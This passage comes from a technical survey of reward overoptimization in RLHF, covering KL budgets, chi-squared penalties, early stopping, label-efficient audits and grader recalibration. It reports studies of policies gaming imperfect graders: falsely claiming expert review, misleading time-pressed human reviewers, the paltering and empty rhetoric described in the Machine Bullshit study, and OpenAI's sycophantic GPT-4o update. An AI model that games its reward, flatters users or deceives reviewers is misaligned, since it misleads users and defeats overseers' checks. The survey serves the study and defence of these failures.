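The second term in the minimum comes from counting the relevant responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the new prompt. On average, the best of N independent normal draws is at most σ · √(2 log N) above the mean. The data don't distinguish the remaining responses from each other, so choosing among them gains nothing.

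K should therefore be near log(pM). With p = 0.01 and M = 100,000, the two terms are equal at a budget of about 7.6 nats, or best-of-5,400. The true gain is then at most 3.9σ. Ten times as much data adds only 2.3 nats to the budget and raises this limit to 4.4σ.

This budget of 7.6 nats is much larger than the roughly 2 nats at which the correlation guarantee disappears for best-of-n at ρ = 0.8. The correlation guarantee is a lower bound on the true gain, while the scaling law is an upper bound, so a policy can use the whole budget and still end up worse than it started.

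The ceiling may also be optimistic. To show that it is nearly attainable, Aouad and colleagues construct a dataset and a grader whose gain grows with K up to log(p√(2M)). In the example, this limit is only 1.5 nats. The two limits grow at the same order in M when p is fixed, but they can give very different budgets when the overlap is small.

This model also differs from practice in that the constructed grader's score is the expected true reward given the comparisons, so selection can't make it misleading. Exceeding the budget in the model therefore wastes movement but causes no harm. With a real grader, which lacks this property, exceeding the budget can make the gold score fall.

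The experiment trained such graders, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters. Aouad and colleagues found each grader's highest gold gain on 128 new prompts, over a range of n up to 8,192. A straight line in √(log M) explained 97.0% to 99.2% of the variation in that peak when the labels had no noise, and 94.7% to 96.3% when about a third of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. Lines in M or √M fitted much worse.

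A line in log M fitted almost as well, with 99.0% against 99.2% for the smallest grader and best-of-n. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for slow growth with the amount of data than for the square root. It used only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates the ideal KL-penalized policy, with no human labels or reinforcement learning. The fits also don't provide a value for p, so a developer can't use them to calculate a budget in nats for a new grader.

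### Coverage and pessimistic scoring

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how close any method can come to a good target policy when it has only samples from the reference policy and an imperfect grader. The answer depends on coverage, which they measure as C, the average density ratio over the target policy's outputs. C equals χ² + 1, so a low C means the reference policy already produces the target's responses fairly often.

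They prove that for any selection method and any feasible C of at least 16, some combination of grader, true reward and target policy leaves the method short of the target by at least ¼ · √(C · ε²), where ε² is the grader's mean squared error on the reference policy's outputs. If ε is 0.1, this lower bound is 0.10 at C = 16 and 0.25 at C = 100. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound has the same form, √χ² times the size of the error, so a better argument can tighten it by only a constant factor unless the developer knows more about where the errors are.

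Best-of-n can match the best possible guarantee if n is well chosen and no response is much more likely under the target policy than under the reference policy. It falls short under the weaker measure of coverage, which limits this likelihood ratio only on average, and its performance declines once n is too large. Huang and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm based on pessimism, which gives less credit to high scores where the data leave more room for error. The algorithm uses a χ² penalty and selects from the reference policy's samples by rejection sampling, which accepts or rejects candidates at random so that the accepted ones follow the desired distribution.

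A short derivation shows what such a penalty does. Maximizing E[w · f] − (β/2) · E[w²] over density ratios with average 1 gives

w = max(0, (f − λ)/β),

where λ is the constant for each prompt that keeps the average at 1. The ratio rises linearly with the score, while under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. For scores between 0 and 1, it can't exceed 1 + 1/β. With β = 0.1, no response becomes more than 11 times as likely, whereas the KL-penalized policy can make a response up to 22,000 times as likely.

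Suppose the false claim of expert review scores 1, everything else scores 0, and the reference policy makes the claim once in a million responses. The KL-penalized policy makes it in about 2% of its responses, and the χ²-penalized policy makes it at most 11 times in a million. The χ² penalty would limit a brilliant answer with the same score and rarity just as much, since the calculation uses only those two quantities.

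Huang and colleagues prove that their pessimistic algorithm has the best possible guarantee, up to constants, and that drawing more samples doesn't eventually make its results worse. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while their algorithm's accuracy levelled off. The developer still has to choose the penalty strength, but can then draw more samples without risking a decline.

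### Stopping early with a proof

A developer can also leave the objective unchanged and stop training before the true reward might fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a rule for when to stop. It represents a policy as a point whose coordinates measure how often the policy takes each action in each state. A reward function is a direction in that space, and the policy's average reward increases as the point moves in that direction.

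Suppose the developer knows that the angle between the score's direction and the true reward's direction is at most θ. If a training step makes an angle φ with the score's direction, the score gain per unit of movement is proportional to cos φ. The angle between the step and the true reward's direction could be as large as φ + θ, so the true reward could fall once φ + θ exceeds 90°, which happens when cos φ is less than sin θ. The developer therefore stops when the score gain per unit of movement drops below sin θ times its largest possible value.

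This closely resembles the correlation bound. Setting cos θ equal to a correlation of 0.8 makes sin θ 0.6, the factor that multiplied √χ² earlier. But the two measure distance differently, because χ² gives more weight to movement toward outputs that the reference policy rarely produces.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule on grids, trees and random environments with up to a few hundred states. The true reward fell at some point during optimization in 19.3% of 30,400 combinations of environment, rewards and settings. The rule prevented every fall, but the policies lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss was usually smaller when the angle was small. The angle was available because the tests used known pairs of rewards, but the guarantee fails if a developer underestimates it.

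Listing the frequency of every possible response is impossible for a language model, but the correlation proof supplies a version of the rule that needs only density ratios. Applied to a single update that changes the ratio from w₁ to w₂, the same three steps show that the true reward can't fall as long as

gain in standardized score ≥ √(1 − ρ²) · √E[(w₂ − w₁)²].

For best-of-n with normal scores and ρ = 0.8, raising n from 3 to 4 passes this test but raising it from 4 to 5 fails, so the rule stops at n = 4. With ρ = 0.95, it stops at n = 10.

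### What a limit preserves and what it costs

If the score and the true reward are in fact jointly normal, stopping at n = 4 gives a true gain of 0.82 standard deviations, while best-of-64 would have given 1.88. The developer gives up more than half of that gain to rule out cases in which best-of-64 does harm. With the better grader, stopping at n = 10 gives 1.46. Improving the grader helps more than the drop in its average error suggests, because it also lets the policy move further between refits.

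One drawback of limiting χ² is that it can block harmless changes. Policy A only makes the whole 0.9 cell more common, and its average residual is zero, but its χ² is 3.4, so a limit of 3 would forbid it. If the cells are well calibrated, the developer can instead limit just the part of the density ratio that no weighted sum of cells reproduces. The average square of that part is zero for policy A and 2.0 for policy B, so this limit restricts movement only where the calibration fit offers no protection.

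Small changes at each token also add up over a long response. Suppose a policy's choice of words changes by 0.01 nats at each of 500 tokens, for a KL divergence of 5 nats over the whole response. Chi-squared divergence compounds from token to token, and if the changes are independent it reaches about 20,000. With a pointwise error of 0.076, the bound on the average residual would be above 10, which is useless for a quantity that can't exceed 1. A developer might instead measure movement on a few features, such as length and confidence, but the bound then holds only if the grader's average error for each combination of features stays the same as the policy changes.

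As long as the policy stays within the limit and reviewers keep the same standards, the labels already collected still bound the average residual. This average is over all the policy's outputs, so the grader can still be badly wrong about a small group of them. Once the policy reaches the limit, further gains require either accepting a looser guarantee or collecting new labels and refitting the grader.

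## Checking the grader with labels on the policy's own outputs

An on-policy label is a careful human verdict on an output of the current policy. Keeping these labels up to date is expensive, because every update to the policy starts to make them outdated. A developer might hope to learn as much from a larger or better-designed fixed test set.

### What a fixed test set leaves open

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who finds that a grader favours some feature, such as length, and edits the scores to remove the bias. The developer then tests the edited grader on a fixed collection of responses, called the audit distribution. If the edit works, training against the new scores produces better responses. But training may instead increase some other unwanted feature without improving quality (bias substitution), or lower quality because the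 edit removed useful information (overcorrection). They prove that no calculation on the audit distribution can always distinguish these three outcomes, even if the audit includes the true reward of every response.

Their proof uses normally distributed features, and a simplified version shows the mechanism. Suppose the grader's score is the sum of a response's length, confidence and quality, each with mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and reviewers care only about quality. The ideal KL-penalized policy raises the average of each feature by that feature's covariance with the score, divided by β. Dropping length from the score therefore lowers the average of any other feature by its covariance with length, divided by β. In the table, β = 1 and only the reference policy varies.

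| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success, but with more confidence |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit data are the same in all four rows because they come from another source, as the responses in public benchmarks usually do. A developer whose labelled responses come from the reference policy is better off, because they can use those responses to estimate the covariances. They can also reweight the old labels by the density ratio to estimate the average residual under a new policy.

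The problem is then precision, because n old labels give an estimate only about as precise as n/(1 + χ²) new ones would. For policy B, with a χ² of 5.4, 10,000 old labels are equivalent to about 1,560 new ones. For best-of-1,000 they are equivalent to 20, and for the policy that falsely claims expert review in half its responses, to less than one.

Lamparth and colleagues also looked for substitution in real training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, for 600 steps against an open reward model, subtracting a penalty for each token in the response. They tested three penalty strengths, with four random seeds for each. The calibration error in the table is for the confidence the policy states in its own answers, not for the grader's scores.

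| | No penalty | Weaker penalty | Stronger penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length, tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error of stated confidence | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have approved the policy in the last column. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the damage.

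Lamparth and colleagues conclude that optimization pressure moved from length to confidence. The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence of harm. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the extra calibration error comes from the drop in accuracy. They did not measure whether the reward favoured confident wording more strongly after the penalty. The experiment also covers only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and the 95% interval for the lowest accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

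Their second experiment, which needed no training, applied a published correction to five reward models. The correction fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it from the score. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the correction strengthened the correlation in three of the four most recent models, which now favored short answers. The win rate of the selected responses fell for two of the five models and rose for two others.

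Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none with enough evidence to certify success. Twelve reported better results from the optimized policy but did not measure what happened to other unwanted features. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimizing against the edited grader from at least two reference policies and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness. They acknowledge that even this check rules out substitution only among the features it measures.

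### A grader that stayed calibrated for 100 steps

A frozen grader doesn't always lose its calibration when a policy trains on it. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tracked one grader through a training run in which an answer key supplied the true label of every output. They work at FuturixAI, which built the grader, a 26-billion-parameter model that reads a solution to a mathematics problem and returns the probability that the final answer is correct. They calibrated it by fitting two parameters to 1,024 labelled solutions from four other models, then froze it.

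The policy, an open-weight model called Qwen3-1.7B, trained for 100 steps with 256 solutions per step. A second run used a "softmax judge", which has the same underlying language model as FuturixAI's grader but takes its probabilities from the model's ordinary next-token predictions. The judge received the same prompt and calibration procedure.

Over 25,600 on-policy solutions, the company's grader had an ECE of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the softmax judge. Its average score stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the policy's accuracy throughout the run, though it could still score individual wrong answers too high. This gap accounts for much of the 0.074. An equal shortfall on every solution wouldn't affect training, because the training method, GRPO, compares each solution's score with the average for the same prompt.

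The policy also improved. Its accuracy on MATH500, a held-out test, rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. A policy trained on the answer key reached 76.9%, and one trained on random rewards reached 72.8%. Solutions grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute this growth to learning rather than to the policy exploiting a preference for length, because solutions grew to 1,049 tokens under the answer key as well.

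The result was different when they trained a policy for 50 steps on only the 1,758 problems that the original model usually failed. The grader gave the policy's answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were correct. The reward in this run also included partial credit for sound steps, which raised the average reward to about 0.46. Accuracy on MATH500 rose to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for training on the answer key, but this difference could be due to chance.

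Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the excess reward to the choice of problems. They had calibrated the grader on problems of mixed difficulty, and the calibration did not hold on a set where 83% of answers are wrong. The policy doesn't seem to have learned to fool the grader, because the share of wrong answers that the grader judged correct stayed at 9–10% throughout.

This failure also shows that an overall average can hide errors in opposite directions. The hard problems make up 31% of the full training set. If the grader also scored them 0.11 too high in the main run, it must have scored the rest about 0.12 too low, because its scores were 0.05 too low on average. A developer who looked only at that average would have concluded that the grader scored slightly too low everywhere.

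The main result is encouraging, but it comes from light optimization. Training lasted only 100 steps, whereas in *Rubric Dropout* the stronger judge's score rose until about step 240 and then declined. In 57% of the groups of eight solutions to the same problem, all eight were right or all eight were wrong, which left the policy little to learn from the grader. The grader was also 15 times the policy's size, and each reward had only one training run. Agnihotri and Kapoor were testing their own company's product, although they have released the grader and say they will release the code and every scored solution.

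Mathematics is also an unusually easy subject to audit, because the answer key provided 25,600 labels at almost no cost.

### Running a check with human reviewers

A check of this kind estimates the gap between the approval rate and the average score for one version of the policy.

1. Freeze the policy and the grader, and decide how many labels to collect.
2. Draw prompts at random from those that the policy will face, and generate one response to each. Several responses to one prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than the same number of responses to different prompts.
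3. Ask reviewers for careful verdicts without showing them the scores. A reviewer who sees a 0.9 may look less hard for errors.
4. Let the grader score a much larger sample of new responses, which needs no labels, and take the average.
5. Subtract the average score from the approval rate.

Step 4 makes the average score almost exact, so nearly all the uncertainty is in the approval rate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent values between 0 and 1, gives the number of labels that puts the estimate within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ:

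n ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this is 3.69/0.005, or 738 labels. A check of this size can detect Policy B's gap of −0.108. The table gives the number of labels needed for other aims, all at 95% confidence.

| Aim | Labels |
|---|---|
| Gap within ±0.05 for one checkpoint | 738 |
| Gap within ±0.05 for 100 checkpoints at once | 1,659 for each |
| Gap within ±0.01 for one checkpoint | 18,445 |
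| Failure rate below 0.1%, if reviewers find no failures | about 3,000 |

The second row divides the 5% chance of error among the 100 checkpoints, so δ is 0.0005 for each. That adds only 921 labels per checkpoint, but every checkpoint needs labels on its own outputs, so the total is 165,900.

These sample sizes are conservative because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any approval rate and any sample size. For the first row, the usual normal approximation gives about 384 labels when the approval rate is 50% and about 138 when it is 90%.

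The last row is instead calculated from the chance that a sample contains no failures. If a policy fails in 0.1% of its responses, that chance is 0.999ⁿ for a sample of n, which drops below 5% at n = 2,995. If the sample contains one failure, it takes about 4,700 labels to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. The calculation assumes that reviewers recognize every failure. If they miss half, 3,000 labels with no failures show only that the true rate is below about 0.2%.

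To check a group separately, the developer needs 738 labels from it. This is easy for long medical answers, because a program can pick them out before anyone reviews them. If only a careful reviewer can recognize the group, and it makes up 1% of outputs, collecting 738 examples means reviewing about 73,800 responses.

### Combining many scores with few labels

The grader's scores can reduce the number of labels even though the grader is the thing under test. Statisticians call the method prediction-powered inference. With N scored responses and a random subset of n labelled ones, it estimates the approval rate as

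(average of f over the N scored responses) + (average of Y − f over the n labelled responses).

The first term would be the answer if the grader were right on average, and the second term corrects the first. The sum is correct on average however bad the grader is, because the labelled responses come from the same policy as the scored ones. The second term is also a direct estimate of the gap.

When N is large, the variance of the estimate is close to Var(Y − f)/n. The variance using reviewers' verdicts alone is Var(Y)/n, so the method helps when the residuals vary less than the verdicts. A poor grader could increase the variance, and the usual remedy is to multiply f by a constant in both terms. With the best constant, the variance is (1 − ρ²) · Var(Y)/n, where ρ is the correlation between score and verdict under the current policy. A correlation of 0.8 leaves 36% of the variance, so about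 138 labels with the grader give the same precision as 384 labels without it.

The saving shrinks as the policy learns to exploit the grader, because exploitation lowers the correlation ρ. At ρ = 0.3, the method needs 91% of the original number of labels. The developer should estimate ρ from the new labels, since a value estimated from the reference policy's outputs could make the sample too small.

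Scores help much less with the last row of the table. The most worrying rare failures are the ones the grader scores highly, and their scores don't help us find them.

### Labels that steer training can't also certify it

The optimizer's curse also affects the audit when a developer uses it to choose a checkpoint. Suppose a developer checks 100 checkpoints with 738 labels each and releases the one with the highest approval rate. If every checkpoint's true rate is 50%, the standard error of each estimate is 1.8 percentage points, and the highest estimate will be about 4.6 points too high on average.

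Labeling a second, independent sample from the chosen checkpoint removes the bias. The developer could use 100 labels on each of the 100 checkpoints to choose one, then 738 new labels to certify it, for a total of 10,738. Comparing all 100 checkpoints with simultaneous guarantees would take 165,900 labels.

Reusing labels is worse when the developer has also used them to refit the grader. If the developer corrects the grader by setting each cell's score to the approval rate of its labels, the average residual on those labels is zero, whatever the true gap is. Lamparth and colleagues describe the same problem for bias corrections. An edit that removes the measured effect of length on the audit distribution passes an audit for length by construction.

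Repeating the check until a checkpoint passes also weakens it. If each attempt has a 5% chance of approving a bad checkpoint, a developer who tests 14 bad checkpoints has a better than even chance of getting at least one approved. To prevent this, the developer can allow a 2.5% chance of error on the first attempt and halve it on each later one, to 1.25% on the second and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The first attempt then takes 877 labels, and each later attempt takes about 139 more than the one before.

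### Choosing a policy at every round

Buying a new sample for every checkpoint wastes the labels from earlier ones. Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, use the whole history instead. In their setting, a developer updates a policy, deploys it, observes some losses and uses them for the next update. A loss might be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and a policy's risk is its average loss. Each round goes as follows:

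1. Make a finite list of versions of the new policy, for example with different sampling temperatures.
2. Estimate each version's risk from all earlier observations, giving more weight to those that it would be likely to produce.
3. Add a safety margin to every estimate.
4. Deploy a version whose estimate plus margin is within the tolerance. If there isn't one, deploy a fallback policy already known to be safe.

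The weights in step 2 have to account for how each policy depends on earlier data. An ordinary density ratio compares the candidate only with the policy that produced a given observation. Guo and colleagues instead base each weight on how likely that observation would be to come last if the history had occurred in a different order. The exact calculation runs over every possible order, so they approximate it. They also add one imaginary observation with the worst possible loss to allow for the next, unseen output.

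The margin has to account for the selection in step 4, since the version that looks safest may be the one whose estimated risk is furthest below its true risk. Guo and colleagues multiply each observation's contribution to the estimation error by a random number from a normal distribution and record the largest resulting error among all the versions. They repeat this many times and, for a failure probability of δ, set the margin to the value that a fraction δ of the recorded errors exceed.

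They prove that, in the limit of many observations, the probability that the policy chosen in a given round exceeds the tolerance is at most δ. This guarantee applies to each round separately, so with δ = 0.1, a run of 100 rounds could exceed the tolerance about 10 times on average. If the rounds failed independently at that rate, the chance of no failures in 100 rounds would be about 1 in 38,000.

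A developer who wants at most a 5% chance of any failure in 100 rounds would need δ = 0.0005 in each. But the guarantee holds only in the limit as the number of observations grows, so it doesn't give a sufficient sample size. The margin for such a small δ also depends on rare values in the simulated distribution. Early in a run, when data are scarce, a Hoeffding bound on a separate sample is safer.

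The theorem also requires every policy to give every possible action some minimum probability. A policy that chooses among a few answers can meet this condition, but free-form text has too many possible responses for any useful minimum.

The experiments included two small decision problems, breast cancer diagnosis and stock selection, in which the policy learned from its own data. The language-model test used SafetyBench, a set of safety questions, and the policy could limit its error rate by declining to answer. Its calibration data started at 512 observations and grew by 128 each round. The method met its targets, but the sequence of checkpoints was fixed beforehand, so the observed losses never influenced training. How well the method works when a language model trains on the same feedback is still unknown.

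### When reviewers approve wrong answers

All these estimates assume the reviewer's verdict is correct. If the policy has learned to write wrong answers that reviewers accept, the estimates will be biased, and a larger sample will make them more precise without correcting the bias.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training on human feedback has this effect. Reviewers had 3 to 10 minutes to judge answers to questions about long stories and solutions to programming problems. Training made the policy better at convincing these reviewers but no better at the tasks.

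Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the code and found faults that encourage bluffing. In the story task, the policy received only the beginning of each story. A language model that compared the shortened and full versions classified about 86–88% of the examples as lacking the information needed to answer. The grader received none of the story, so it could reward an argument only for how convincing it sounded.

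Chandna and colleagues then repeated one version of the story experiment with a newer model, full stories for both policy and grader, and a few smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the grader's score rose. Shortening the stories therefore explains most of the lost accuracy, but it can't be the only reason the original policy got worse as its score improved.

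The critique doesn't settle what happens with human reviewers, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part of the study. They accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, and doubt only that this experiment measures how often it does. The original study's first author told them that the study left out the stories because it followed earlier work in which human judges also lacked the full text. An audit should give reviewers the source material and enough time to use it.

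*Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly found that training on feedback raised a model's ratings but made its responses more misleading. After training, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a test called Marketplace, four kinds of misleading language became more common: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression). Someone auditing only satisfaction would have judged this training a success.

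If careful review is too slow for the whole sample, the developer can apply it to a random part. The formula for prediction-powered inference still works, with the quick verdict in place of the grader's score:

approval rate = (average quick verdict) + (average of careful minus quick, on the responses with both).

Hurried reviewers approve 84% of responses from the policy whose answers are 80% unsupported. On responses that get both kinds of review, the careful reviewers' approval rate is 0.50 lower, so the estimate of the rate that careful review of everything would give is 0.84 − 0.50 = 0.34. If careful reviewers never approve a response that hurried ones reject, about 384 double reviews estimate this correction to within ±0.05. The method corrects errors caused by haste but can't reveal those that careful reviewers also miss.

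### OpenAI's sycophantic update

A developer can also collect many on-policy verdicts but ask the wrong question. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

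Before the release, the results of OpenAI's fixed evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The user trial tested the updated policy's own outputs, so it avoided the weakness of a fixed test set. But it measured whether users were pleased, which was close to what the new reward encouraged. None of the evaluations OpenAI required before deployment tracked sycophancy.

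Some of the expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the positive results from users and chose to release the update. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. At the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

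OpenAI published no measurements of how much each change contributed, so its account is weak evidence about the cause. The account is better evidence about the check, because the company describes its own mistake and says which results it relied on. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let qualitative concerns block a launch even when user trials look good. A blind review would test for sycophancy by also asking reviewers whether each response agrees with the user on a point where a careful adviser would not.

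## Recalibrating the grader while the policy trains

When a check finds that the grader's scores no longer match the verdicts, the developer can correct the grader and continue training. Reweighting the old labels requires no new verdicts, refitting the grader between rounds of training requires a new batch each time, and correcting it continuously requires a steady supply throughout the run.

### Reweighting the old labels

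More data from the reference policy may not help, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows. With unlimited comparisons, training finds the reward model with the lowest average loss on that policy's responses, but the current policy needs the model with the lowest average loss on its own. These would be the same model if the model class contained the true human reward. A real network only approximates that reward, and the best approximation depends on which responses are common. So after the first policy update, the estimate is generally inconsistent, meaning it doesn't approach the model the current policy needs as the data grow.

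Suppose a grader must give everything in the 0.9 cell the same score. The best score is then 0.90 for the reference policy and 0.73 for policy B. We can compute the 0.73 from the old labels by weighting each verdict by policy B's density ratio.

Ackermann and colleagues propose off-policy corrected reward modeling (OCRM), which applies this idea to a whole reward model by multiplying each old comparison's loss by its density ratio. In the example, the correction fixes the average, but both kinds of answer still get the same score. The correction therefore doesn't push the policy toward the plain answers, and the score will be wrong again when the mix changes.

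Large density ratios leave little usable data. For policy B, 10,000 old verdicts are about as informative as 1,560 new ones. Comparisons lose even more, because each contains two responses and its weight is the product of their ratios. If every prompt has the same mix of responses, 10,000 old comparisons are about as informative as 245 new ones for policy B, and less informative than a single new one for best-of-1,000.

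The error bound in Ackermann and colleagues has the same weakness. Let W be the largest weight, C the largest possible loss on a comparison and N the number of comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ, the reweighted model's loss on the current policy's responses exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most

4W · R_N + W · C · √(2 log(2/δ) / N),

where R_N measures how flexible the class of models is and shrinks as N grows. Their experiments used 278,496 comparisons. With C = 1 and δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.005 if every weight is 1. For policy B, a pair of unsupported answers has a weight of 400, which raises the term to 2.1, more than the largest possible loss.

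The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which developers often use to judge weights, can be high even when the weights are useless. Suppose half of the policy's responses falsely claim expert review and none of the 10,000 old responses do. Every old response then has a weight of about 0.5. Because the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the full 10,000, so the developer must also check the average weight.

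Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001 in all their language-model experiments to limit their spread. A pair that has become 400 times as likely then gets a weight of 1.006, and one that has become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely gets 0.90. The corrected model therefore trains on almost the same objective as the original one.

The policies nevertheless improved. A larger reward model supplied the true preferences, and OCRM retrained the smaller one after every 100,000 training samples. On a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the policy's summaries beat the reference summaries in 62.9% of comparisons after ordinary training, averaged over three seeds. One retraining raised this to 71.4% and two to 73.6%. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, two retrainings raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%, but no humans judged the outputs in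 either test.

Much of the improvement may come from OCRM also resetting the KL penalty's reference point to the current policy at each retraining, which lets the policy move further. In a single-seed comparison, the win rate was 59.6% with ordinary training, 67.5% with a moved reference point and the old reward model, 68.6% with full OCRM and one retraining, and 71.7% with two. None of these variants retrained the reward model with equal weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. In another comparison, nearby settings of the flattening power gave win rates from 70.0% to 74.4%, so a one-point difference means little.

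### Refitting on fresh labels

The developer can avoid large weights by pausing training, collecting new labels for outputs from the current policy π_k, and running the patching algorithm again. The fit distribution is now π_k's output distribution, so every earlier result applies with density ratios measured relative to π_k. The guarantee holds for π_k up to the tolerance and sampling error. It also extends to later policies that change only how common the listed cells are, but it weakens as training changes the policy in other ways.

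Fresh labels also make new errors easier to correct. On the reference policy's outputs, the unsupported answers had a violation of 0.0072, too small to patch at α = 0.01. Under policy B, they make up 20% of outputs and their violation is 0.144. If the developer has listed them as a group, the next fit scores them 0.18 and the plain answers 0.98, and these scores are correct for any mix of the two.

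Several short steps with a refit between them are much safer than one long step. Suppose each round of training has the effect of best-of-3, and the refits don't change how the grader ranks responses. Six rounds then amount to best-of-729. A single step of that size has a χ² of 364, so the Cauchy–Schwarz bound on the average residual is 19 times the pointwise error. Each best-of-3 round has a χ² of 0.8 relative to the policy before it, so the bound is 0.89 times the pointwise error under that earlier policy.

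But the pointwise error can grow from round to round, because training favours outputs that the grader overrates. If the developer hasn't listed the unsupported answers, a refit on policy B's outputs lowers the grader's score for the whole cell to 0.73. The average residual is zero again, but the pointwise error is now 0.30, up from 0.076 under the reference policy. To keep the same bound, the policy could move only 0.065 times as far in χ² in the next round as it could in the first.

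Each round of recalibration requires a new batch of labels. With 100 groups and ten score levels, there are 1,000 cells. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 2,100 labels are enough to estimate every cell's violation to within 0.05 at 95% confidence, and about 53,000 are enough for 0.01. Six rounds would take about 13,000 labels for 0.05 or 320,000 for 0.01.

Pooling the labels from all rounds to save on labeling fits the grader to a mixture of old and new policies. Suppose we have 10,000 labels each from the reference policy, policy B and a later policy that writes only responses in the 0.9 cell, 80% of them unsupported. The cell then has 17,500 labels with an approval rate of 52%, while the later policy's rate is 34%. Dropping the old labels removes this error, but also the evidence about outputs that the policy has stopped writing.

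Many iterative methods collect new outputs but no new human verdicts. Ackermann and colleagues describe the training of Llama 3 and the RLHF Workflow method as repeated rounds in which a pretrained reward model labels pairs of new outputs. They also tested a method that retrains the reward model on the policy's outputs with synthetic labels. It did worse than ordinary training in three of four settings, with a win rate of 57.1% compared with 62.9% in the summarization task with three seeds. They found no public implementation and wrote their own, so the comparison may understate the method.

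*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, which updates the reward model at every training step, also without new labels. R2M feeds the policy's hidden states, its internal numerical representations of a response, into the layers that produce the score. After each policy update, it takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, treats the higher-scoring one as preferred, and trains those layers on the pair. The loss also has a term that spreads the scores apart.

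Huang, Xia and colleagues report that R2M raised win rates by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general requests, and by 6.3 points on summarization. They also found that responses with the same preference label have more similar hidden states, so these states may well carry information that the text representation lacks.

But R2M's updates can't guarantee calibration, because they don't use human verdicts. If two groups of reviewers disagreed about every response the policy now writes, R2M would make identical updates for both, and the resulting scores couldn't match both sets of verdicts. If an unsupported answer scores slightly above a plain one, R2M treats it as the preferred response and widens the gap. A developer could still use the hidden states to define groups and calibrate those groups with on-policy labels.

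### Correcting the grader after every label

Online multicalibration updates the scores after each verdict, so it never has to assume that the next output resembles the last. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Online Multivalid Learning*, give an algorithm for predictions on a sequence that an adversary chooses. Applied to a grader, each round goes as follows:

1. The policy writes a response, and the grader determines which groups it belongs to.
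2. The grader chooses a probability distribution over score levels and draws a score from it.
3. A reviewer gives a verdict without seeing the score.
4. The algorithm adds the residual to a running total for every cell that contains the response.

The guarantee holds for every possible sequence, including one chosen by an adversary who knows all past scores and verdicts. It therefore covers the sequences that training produces, where the policy's outputs depend on past scores but without malice. It also covers reviewers whose standards change, although it only matches the scores to the verdicts they give.

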